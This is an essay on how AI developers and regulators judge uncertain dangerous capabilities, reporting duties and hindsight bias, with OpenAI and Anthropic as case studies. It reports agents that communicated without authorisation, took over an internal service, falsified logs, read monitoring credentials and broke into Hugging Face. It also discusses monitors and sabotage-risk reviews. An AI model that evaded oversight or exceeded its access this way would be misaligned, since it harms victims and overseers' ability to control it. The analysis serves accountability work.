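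The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), these safeguards are meant to stop a model with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the system card that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.

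A July 2025 critique titled *ChatGPT Agent* had already argued that it was unclear which capabilities would trigger OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment. The main trigger seemed to be autonomy, which OpenAI didn't appear to measure.

OpenAI may well be right about what it meant, but on its reading the duty has two conditions, and it treated uncertainty about them differently. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability without definitive evidence, but didn't assume that it had long-range autonomy. Suppose the chance of the first is 60% and the chance of the second is 30%. If they are independent, there is an 18% chance that the model has both, which is far too high to dismiss. A developer that is cautious about only one of the two conditions can still release the model without the safeguards.

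When no decisive test exists for a capability, a policy can handle the doubt in three ways. It can treat the capability as present until someone invents a good test, which in this case would lead to the same result as the Midas Project's reading. It can treat the capability as absent, though then the duty may never apply to anyone. Or it can name a substitute measure in advance, such as the length of the longest task the model reliably completes alone. The third option is probably best, if the company commits to the measure before seeing the results. OpenAI, by contrast, published its clarification in the system card of the model it excused.

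SB 53 offers a more open way to fix unclear wording, since it lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Courts could also encourage clear drafting by reading ambiguous frameworks against the companies that wrote them, as they often do with contracts. But courts tend to resolve doubts in favour of the accused when a penalty is at stake, so OpenAI's argument might succeed.

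### Astra

OpenAI's next major precautionary decision concerned Astra, a model it was still developing. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It had reached this conclusion the previous night, after several days of tests and expert assessments. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

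OpenAI acted on the mere possibility that Astra met the threshold. It tightened its security, paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

OpenAI's doubt had gone by 1 September, when it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that "we now believe Astra meets" the threshold. Astra had achieved a perfect score on a public test of hacking ability, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on the new test than the company's previous model. In expert-led assessments, it also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating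 system. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026).

If the framework had required OpenAI to believe that Astra was over the threshold, the extra safeguards could have started 25 days later. Astra was in development during those days, and the framework requires protections for a Critical model during development. OpenAI's caution turned out to be justified, though we can't tell from one case how often such caution will be. The experts could settle the question because a single working demonstration proves that a capability exists. If Astra had failed every test, OpenAI would still have had to decide how many failures were enough to rule the capability out.

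The 7 August statement didn't create a duty to report an incident, because nothing had happened. But it could have affected whether a later incident had to be reported. If Astra had deceived OpenAI's monitors on 10 August, the statement would have made it hard for the company to argue that the deception had little bearing on catastrophic risk.

### Knowing about models that don't exist yet

Anthropic went further in November 2026. It declared, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to meet this threshold. One is to have models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, if automated research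 plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in the scale of training, so doubling the rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the card was about one model and the filing was about the direction of the company's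 research.

A good reason to let expectations count here is that test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, so a company that waits for them will act late. In an earlier version of the filing, on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold.

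Expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the filing omits which upcoming models the forecast covers, how large a speed-up the company predicts and when it should arrive. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that its outside evaluator found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic now needs less certainty to declare the threshold met, but the declaration does not oblige it to stop or delay anything. Once the threshold is met, the company plans to keep logs of all critical AI-development work and have AI check them for threats, research stronger security, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. The most demanding protections, such as security against attackers backed by the most powerful states, are recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it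 can't commit to following alone.

Under Article 52(1) of the EU's AI Act, the two-week notice period can also start before a model meets the condition for systemic risk, when "it becomes known" that the model will meet it. Developers can know this early because they plan their computing long in advance, and the Act presumes that a model meets the condition once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

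Suppose that on 1 February a developer approves a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, which will start on 1 March and last 90 days at a steady rate. The model will pass 10^25 operations after 30 days, on 31 March. The developer already knows this on 1 February, so its notice is due on 15 February, two weeks before training starts, rather than on 14 April, two weeks after the model passes the mark. The run could still fail or the company could cancel it, so "known" here can only mean practically certain.

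The Act also puts the burden of proof on the provider. If a provider thinks its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition, it must present its arguments with its notice, and the Commission can reject them if they are too weak.

Specific abilities are much harder to predict than computing use. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for tests with enough of a safety buffer that their results would still hold for a model with six times as much effective training. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance in October 2024, it admitted that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of this kind. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice therefore promise only to estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their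 assumptions and uncertainties.

Such forecasts can be useful without being precise. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI predicted that its models would cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future", and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first it treated as High. A forecast like that is a good reason to start building safeguards, but a poor reason to hold back the current model, which may be well below the threshold.

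### Why the standard can be lower before release

Supporters of precaution usually argue that it is worse to leave out a needed safeguard, which could lead to a disaster, than to waste money on an unnecessary one. But safeguards can cost far more than filling in an incident report, so this argument doesn't justify a low standard of evidence for every capability.

In the biological-weapons example, the safeguards cost $50 million. Without them, a model that has the ability has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, or $100 million on average. With no further testing, the safeguards are worth their cost only if there is at least a 50% chance that the model has the ability. If an attack would cause $50 billion in damage, the average rises to $5 billion, and a 1% chance is enough to justify the safeguards. The cannot-rule-out standard therefore makes most sense for the most dangerous capabilities,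 which is roughly where Anthropic and OpenAI have used it.

Incident reports should require more certainty than pre-release duties, even though they take less effort. A developer can almost never rule out that some incident has escaped its notice. If it had to report whenever it couldn't, it would file reports constantly, and the regulator would learn nothing from them. Before release, a developer can respond usefully to a mere doubt by holding the model back and running more tests.

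A developer usually has time to investigate a doubt about its model before release. An incident report is due within days because the event has already happened and others may be in danger, but a release date can usually move, and a few weeks' delay costs less than permanent safeguards. Releasing too early can be impossible to undo, especially if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. It would therefore be reasonable for a slight doubt to trigger a temporary hold, and to require more evidence before making an expensive safeguard permanent.

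### Objections

As models improve, developers may find it impossible to show that a dangerous capability is absent. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under a strict rule requiring safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out a capability, that admission might have been enough to trigger them. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the current version, Anthropic says it changed its approach because a pause by one careful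 company could let the least careful ones set the pace of AI development.

If nobody can show that a capability is absent, the developer can try to show that the model is safe even with it. Anthropic takes this approach in its recommendations for the industry, under which developers would make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. The argument can rely at first on what the model can't do, but later it has to rely on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the model behaves. This approach seems right, and it keeps the burden of proof on the developer. The judgement is still just as subjective, though, because people disagree about what makes an argument strong. Anthropic concludes that the recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which arguments were adequate.

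Precaution can also go too far. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it was monitoring. It also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the interruptions could affect long tasks unrelated to security, and that tasks would stop for customers who use the model through their own software. The safeguards could reduce security if they keep defenders from finding flaws before attackers do. And if a company treats every new model as High, people can no longer use the label to identify which models are worrying.

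These drawbacks are a reason to make precautionary ratings provisional. A developer that adds safeguards because it is unsure could state what evidence would let it remove them and when it will review them. It could also publish its estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous, so that readers could tell a model it thinks is probably dangerous from one it just hasn't cleared. Restricting only the riskiest uses also reduces the drawbacks. For example, OpenAI released Astra widely but initially limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

 

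In all these cases, the company itself judges how uncertain it is about what its model can do. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy make the final decision. Both companies can also change their standards. Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard in the month it released Opus 4, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised how the company handled its commitments around that release. Commercial pressure may make a company more willing to rule out a capability when the safeguards would be most inconvenient.

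Outside checks would help more than better wording. A regulator could set how improbable a capability must be to count as ruled out, and let an independent evaluator repeat the tests the developer used to clear a model. OpenAI voluntarily promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. A legal duty would also cover developers that don't want outside testing.

A law that imposes these duties should protect honest statements of doubt. If prosecutors could present "we cannot rule it out" as an admission that the developer knew of the capability, lawyers would advise developers never to write it. A court should treat the statement as evidence that the developer had reason to investigate and add safeguards, but should require further evidence before finding that the developer knew.

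## Judging afterwards what was known at the time

When a regulator or court looks for that further evidence, it already knows what happened. It has to work out what people at the company were aware of on a particular date and ignore anything learned later. This is difficult because the fullest account of events is usually one investigators wrote afterwards.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in dates the first message between the company's agents to 12 May 2026, but the first human observation it mentions came about two weeks later. Agents took over an internal software service on 26 June, and responders discovered this on 5 July. Investigators learned only after the break-in that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the model's training runs. A reader of the report now sees these events in order, but nobody at OpenAI is known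 to have seen them that way at the time.

Journalists can easily confuse what a developer knew at the time with what it learned later. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI knew in late May that its models "were exploiting a flaw" to reach the internet. According to OpenAI, a team noticed around then that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The technical report explains which flaw made this possible, but doesn't say that the team knew about the flaw in May.

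### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test result | What the test showed and when | Whether anyone read or understood it |
| Alert and access log | When the alert went out and whose account opened it | What that person made of it |
| Message | What the sender wrote, when and to whom | Whether the recipient read it or agreed |
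| Risk report | What the company was prepared to state on that date | Doubts that staff had but left out |
| Release decision | What risk the decision-makers were willing to run | Whether they had overlooked the danger or accepted it |
| Forecast | What someone expected before the outcome | Whether the company shared that expectation |
| Staff testimony | How people explain the records | Whether they would have said the same at the time |

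The best evidence of what someone understood is usually something they wrote before the outcome. In the March example, an access log could prove that the engineer opened the monitoring log on 10 March. A message to a colleague that read "gap in the log, probably the logger crashing again" would also prove what the engineer thought the gap meant.

Decisions are harder to interpret as evidence of what people knew. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, which fits its account that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board. But leaders who knew about it might also have restarted the tests if they thought the repairs were good enough, so the decision alone doesn't show whether they knew.

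Another problem with testimony is that memories change. In another study from 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. An employee who says "we all saw this coming" may therefore be sincere but wrong. Employees who fear blame also have a reason to remember that they didn't see it coming.

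Companies write risk reports with some care, so the reports are good evidence of a company's official view but may not reveal private views. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that its models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". This proves that Anthropic had considered the possibility, but not that it thought it likely. The report also divides its case into numbered claims, many of which include a likelihood, so a later reader can check each one separately.

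When a company revises a rating, it should keep the old one on file. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that document, Anthropic retroactively changed an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter). The original rating is evidence of what Anthropic believed before it found the gap. If only the revised rating survived, a later reader might conclude that the company had known about the gap all along.

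### How much hindsight changes people's judgement

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable after learning that it happened. People read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, compared with about 57% among those who had been told that the British won. In a further experiment, people who knew the outcome were asked to answer as if they didn't, and they largely failed. A court that asks what a developer should have expected is also trying to set aside its knowledge of the outcome.

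In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates watched a 30-minute slide show with recorded testimony about a city's new drawbridge. Ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge in winter and cause a flood. The city could prevent this by paying an operator $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million. Under the Learned Hand formula, the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

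One group heard the evidence as a planning committee deciding whether the city should hire the operator. The others heard almost the same evidence as jurors, in a case where the city had decided against hiring the operator and a flood had then damaged a bakery. The jurors were told to use only the information available when the city made its decision. Of the planners, 24% (6 of 25) would have hired the operator, but 57% of the jurors (29 of 51) found that the city should have.

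The groups were so small that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The participants were also students who judged alone, and people may be more inclined to blame someone at a trial than in a planning meeting. But Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment that found the effect in judges too. Those who knew the outcome of a criminal case thought the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

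Some of the shift can be rational. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly risk of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, for an average of 12.5%. A flood in the first winter is four times as likely if the risk is 20%, so seeing one should raise the juror's average to 17%. That is a better estimate of the danger, but it is the wrong number for judging the city, which had to decide before the flood.

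*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* describes a second error, outcome bias, which leads us to assume that people who cause accidents were careless. Someone could recognize that an attack had looked unlikely and still condemn the developer because of what happened to the victim.

### Remedies

Telling people about the bias doesn't help much. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, half of the jurors heard a judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to think of other ways events could have turned out. Of those jurors, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of the others. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but earlier studies had also found warnings, rewards and requests to try harder ineffective.

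The methods that reduced hindsight bias, though only partially, required people to complete a task, such as giving reasons why a different outcome might have occurred or listing facts that supported it. An investigator could similarly be required to write down every explanation of an alert that was reasonable at the time, with the evidence for each, before judging the person who chose the wrong one.

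Another proposal is to split a trial so that jurors judge the decision before they hear about the outcome. Juries may find liability less often in split trials, but jurors can usually guess that something went wrong, since otherwise there would be no trial.

A regulator could reduce hindsight bias by using a panel of security engineers who don't know what happened. It would give them the material that the company's responders had, mixed with dozens of routine alerts, and ask what they would do about each item. If 17 out of 20 would have stopped the test, the responders probably should have too. If only four would have, the case against the responders depends largely on hindsight.

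Engineers who haven't heard of the Hugging Face incident would be hard to find. An AI model whose training ended before July 2026 could serve as an additional reviewer, since its training data can't include the outcome, though its judgement may differ from a competent engineer's in other ways.

### OpenAI's two findings

OpenAI's first finding about itself was that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is weaker than saying they should have. It is also weaker than The Next Web's headline, because an earlier response might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI did respond on 5 and 6 July by taking the compromised service offline and restricting what agents could do, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face less than a week later.

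Even so, the finding is useful evidence of what OpenAI should have known, because it concerns signals that its own staff had seen. The alert on 27 June is the strongest example, because the responders found the message board and still advised that the test could continue. A blind panel could judge that advice fairly if its file left out the takeover of the service, which nobody discovered until 5 July.

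The second finding concerns the system that now monitors the written reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI says that if this system had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, by 10 July at the latest. This does not by itself show that OpenAI should have known by then.

But that conclusion doesn't follow from the finding alone, because OpenAI revised and expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Under the asbestos and implant cases, a company is judged by the methods available at the time, so the test should use the version of the monitor that existed in early July.

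OpenAI's statement also omits the monitor's false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged one run in a hundred at random would be useless, but it would almost certainly flag at least one agent in an attack that involved enough of them. An alarm is also only useful if someone understands it, as the alert of 27 June showed. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing unexplained activity also dates from after the break-in.

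A better argument is that OpenAI should have had some monitor of this kind. It had long monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, so it knew how to use the technique, but it had paid less attention to research tests. If an outside evaluator ran the early July version of the monitor on the saved records, with the settings OpenAI then used for coding agents, and it raised a clear alarm, OpenAI would find it hard to explain why it hadn't been using the monitor on tests of hacking ability.

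In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars using a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent before it, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. The improvement can still be evidence that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that. So a plaintiff could cite the new monitor to rebut a claim by OpenAI that monitoring these tests was impossible, but generally couldn't cite it to prove that leaving them unmonitored was careless.

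### Fixing the date in advance

Lawmakers can save courts some of this work by tying deadlines to steps that leave a dated record. One example is 10 CFR Part 21, the US rules for nuclear suppliers and operators, which separate discovery, evaluation and notice. Discovery occurs when someone completes the document that first identifies a fault that could be associated with a substantial safety hazard. The company then has 60 days to evaluate the fault, and must send the regulator an interim report if it can't finish in time. Once it has finished and found a reportable defect, it has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, and two more days to notify the regulator.

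Dating discovery from a company's paperwork means nobody has to prove what an engineer knew. However, a company that is slow to write up a fault is also treated as discovering it late.

The consumer-product rule normally allows a company ten working days to investigate. After that, the regulator treats the company as having all the information that a reasonable and diligent investigation would have produced, so the company gains nothing by wasting the time.

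Since 2023, US securities rules have required a listed company to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of determining that the attack is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company makes that determination itself, but must do so "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the attack. When the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule, it gave an example of unreasonable delay: a board committee deliberately putting off its meeting past the normal time. The example covers an obvious way to stall, but leaves room to argue about what else is unreasonable.

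The table applies the three clocks to the earlier example. On 9 June, a colleague works out that the model has been hiding activity and writes it up the same day. On 22 June, after a second positive test, the company becomes convinced that it has a reportable incident.

| Rule | Report due if the company is convinced on 22 June | Latest date if it keeps investigating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | 1 July | 8 August, for an interim report |
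| Consumer products | 23 June | 2 July, unless the company can justify a longer investigation |
| Securities | 26 June | No fixed date |

A law for AI could combine the best parts of these rules. A developer could have one day to write up a surprising result and ten to evaluate it. After that, the law would treat the developer as knowing what a diligent evaluation would have found. Sixty days is too long because a model can attack another company within a week of a warning.

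Someone still has to decide which results count as surprising. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to bypass another organisation's security. What the team saw in late May seems to qualify. It would be unfair to judge that team by a list that didn't exist at the time, but the next team to see such behaviour will find it hard to argue that it didn't matter.

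### A log entry for a surprising result

Here is what a useful entry might look like for the first positive test in the example.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Result produced | 15 June, 09:40 |
| First opened by | Security engineer, 15 June, 10:15 |
| What happened | The model completed a simulated attack on a company network without human help |
| Test conditions | Model version, prompts, tools, token limit, number of runs; location of the full transcripts |
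| Estimate before the test | 20% chance that the model has the capability (recorded 12 June) |
| Estimate now | 78% |
| Other explanations | Fault in the scoring software; the model had seen the answers in training |
| What would settle it | A second test with a different method, due 22 June |
| Who knows | Head of security, told 15 June, 11:00 |
| Decision, and who made it | Pause internal use until the second result; head of security |
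| Reporting deadline | 18 June in New York, if this supports a reasonable belief |
| Later additions | Dated and signed, with nothing above changed |

The estimate from 12 June is the most valuable line, because it was written before the result could be known. The line for other explanations uses the one kind of remedy for hindsight bias that has shown some success, and people fill it in before an outcome can distort their judgement.

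Staff will sometimes write defensively. A developer could enter 5% for everything so that it never appears to have believed in a danger. But regulators can compare many estimates with the outcomes. If a developer gave 100 surprising results a 5% chance of being real and 30 turned out to be real, its low estimates are no defence, and they suggest that it wasn't assessing the results honestly or competently.

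The log would be a burden if it covered every test. A developer could limit it to results outside a range that the testers wrote down beforehand, which would also prevent the testers from deciding afterwards that they had expected a result.

### When records are missing

The EU's Code of Practice warns that information about an incident can be dispersed or lost, and its signatories promise to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. California requires developers to keep, for five years, the unredacted versions of what they publish. It has no similar rule for test transcripts or access logs, which are usually better evidence of who knew what.

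Responders who want to remove an intruder quickly may unintentionally destroy evidence by wiping the machines that hold it. OpenAI deserves credit for preserving the storage of its compromised service on 5 July, before it had any idea that Hugging Face would be involved.

AI agents may also falsify the records, as OpenAI's agents did with their activity logs. According to The Next Web, the agents also read stored credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Developers therefore need to keep a copy of the logs in a system that their models can't access.

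If a company should have kept a record and didn't, a court may draw an adverse inference, meaning that it assumes the record would have hurt the company's case. For electronic records in American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge tell a jury to make that assumption only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. The rule covers records that a company should have preserved because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one. Fifteen states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents, so OpenAI could hardly say now that it doesn't expect a lawsuit.

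The rule does little about logs that a developer routinely deleted before anyone thought of suing, and nothing about logs it never made. A legal duty to keep specified records would cover both cases. If a developer had no access logs for a dangerous-capability test, a regulator could then presume that staff opened the result on the day it arrived, unless the developer proved otherwise. This presumption would sometimes hurt an honest developer that lost its logs by accident, but the developer could protect itself cheaply by keeping a second copy.

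Involving lawyers can make some records unavailable even if no one deletes them. In OpenAI's response, outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, assisted the company's outside lawyers. This common practice often lets a company keep the experts' analysis confidential in a lawsuit, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts, such as when someone opened an alert.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish the records of what their agents did and what engineers had asked of them. That would make it much harder to give a false account of events later. But such records can contain victims' secrets and instructions for repeating an attack, so giving them confidentially to a regulator seems wiser.

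### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside assessor can check what a company says it understands about its model while people still remember the evidence and before anyone knows whether a disaster will follow. METR did this several times with Anthropic in 2026.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed a document about Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had shared on 3 March. METR said its confidence had grown partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It was right to mention this separately, because those weeks are evidence about the model but not about the quality of Anthropic's reasoning when it wrote the document. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, and recommended reading the original, which assessed the report as METR had first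 received it. With both versions available, later readers can separate METR's first judgement from its revisions.

Anthropic's August report rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. So Anthropic may have been right on poor evidence. If a disaster had followed, Anthropic's report would have been good evidence that the company should have investigated more thoroughly.

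The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether its conclusions followed from the evidence in it, but not whether Anthropic had left out something it knew. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, even though the review was critical. A veto makes favourable reviews less convincing, because the public might never see an unfavourable one.

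METR could look much deeper in its next review. In August, Anthropic had said that its models had not reached its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR then spent 11 weeks checking this against internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold by then.

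This finding is about the models and the pace of research, and it doesn't show what Anthropic believed. Anthropic's August statement may have been sincere but mistaken. Whether it was reasonable depends on how clear the evidence was in the summer, and METR had several more months of data when it looked back.

Suppose Anthropic's models normally gain 10 points a year on some index of ability, and that the rate doubled in October 2025. By mid-July 2026 they would be 7.5 points above the old trend, and by mid-October 10 points above it. If individual scores vary by several points either way, the change could be arguable in July and obvious in October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that adding recent internal models raised the actual estimate from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9.

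Forecasts from before the review also help Anthropic's case. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. If well-informed outsiders expected so little, it is easier to believe that people at Anthropic honestly missed a doubling. But Anthropic had less excuse for missing one than the outsiders did, because it had the scores of its unreleased models and they didn't.

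The public can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, and according to METR, much of what was redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways anyway. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them as necessary to protect commercial secrets and avoid showing other developers how to go faster.

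Those are fair reasons not to publish the evidence, but they don't justify keeping it from a regulator. METR's full report is about 100 pages long, and Anthropic could deposit a sealed copy with the state. If a court in 2030 needed to know what the company could have seen in July 2026, it could then read what METR wrote within months of that date instead of relying on people's memories four years later.
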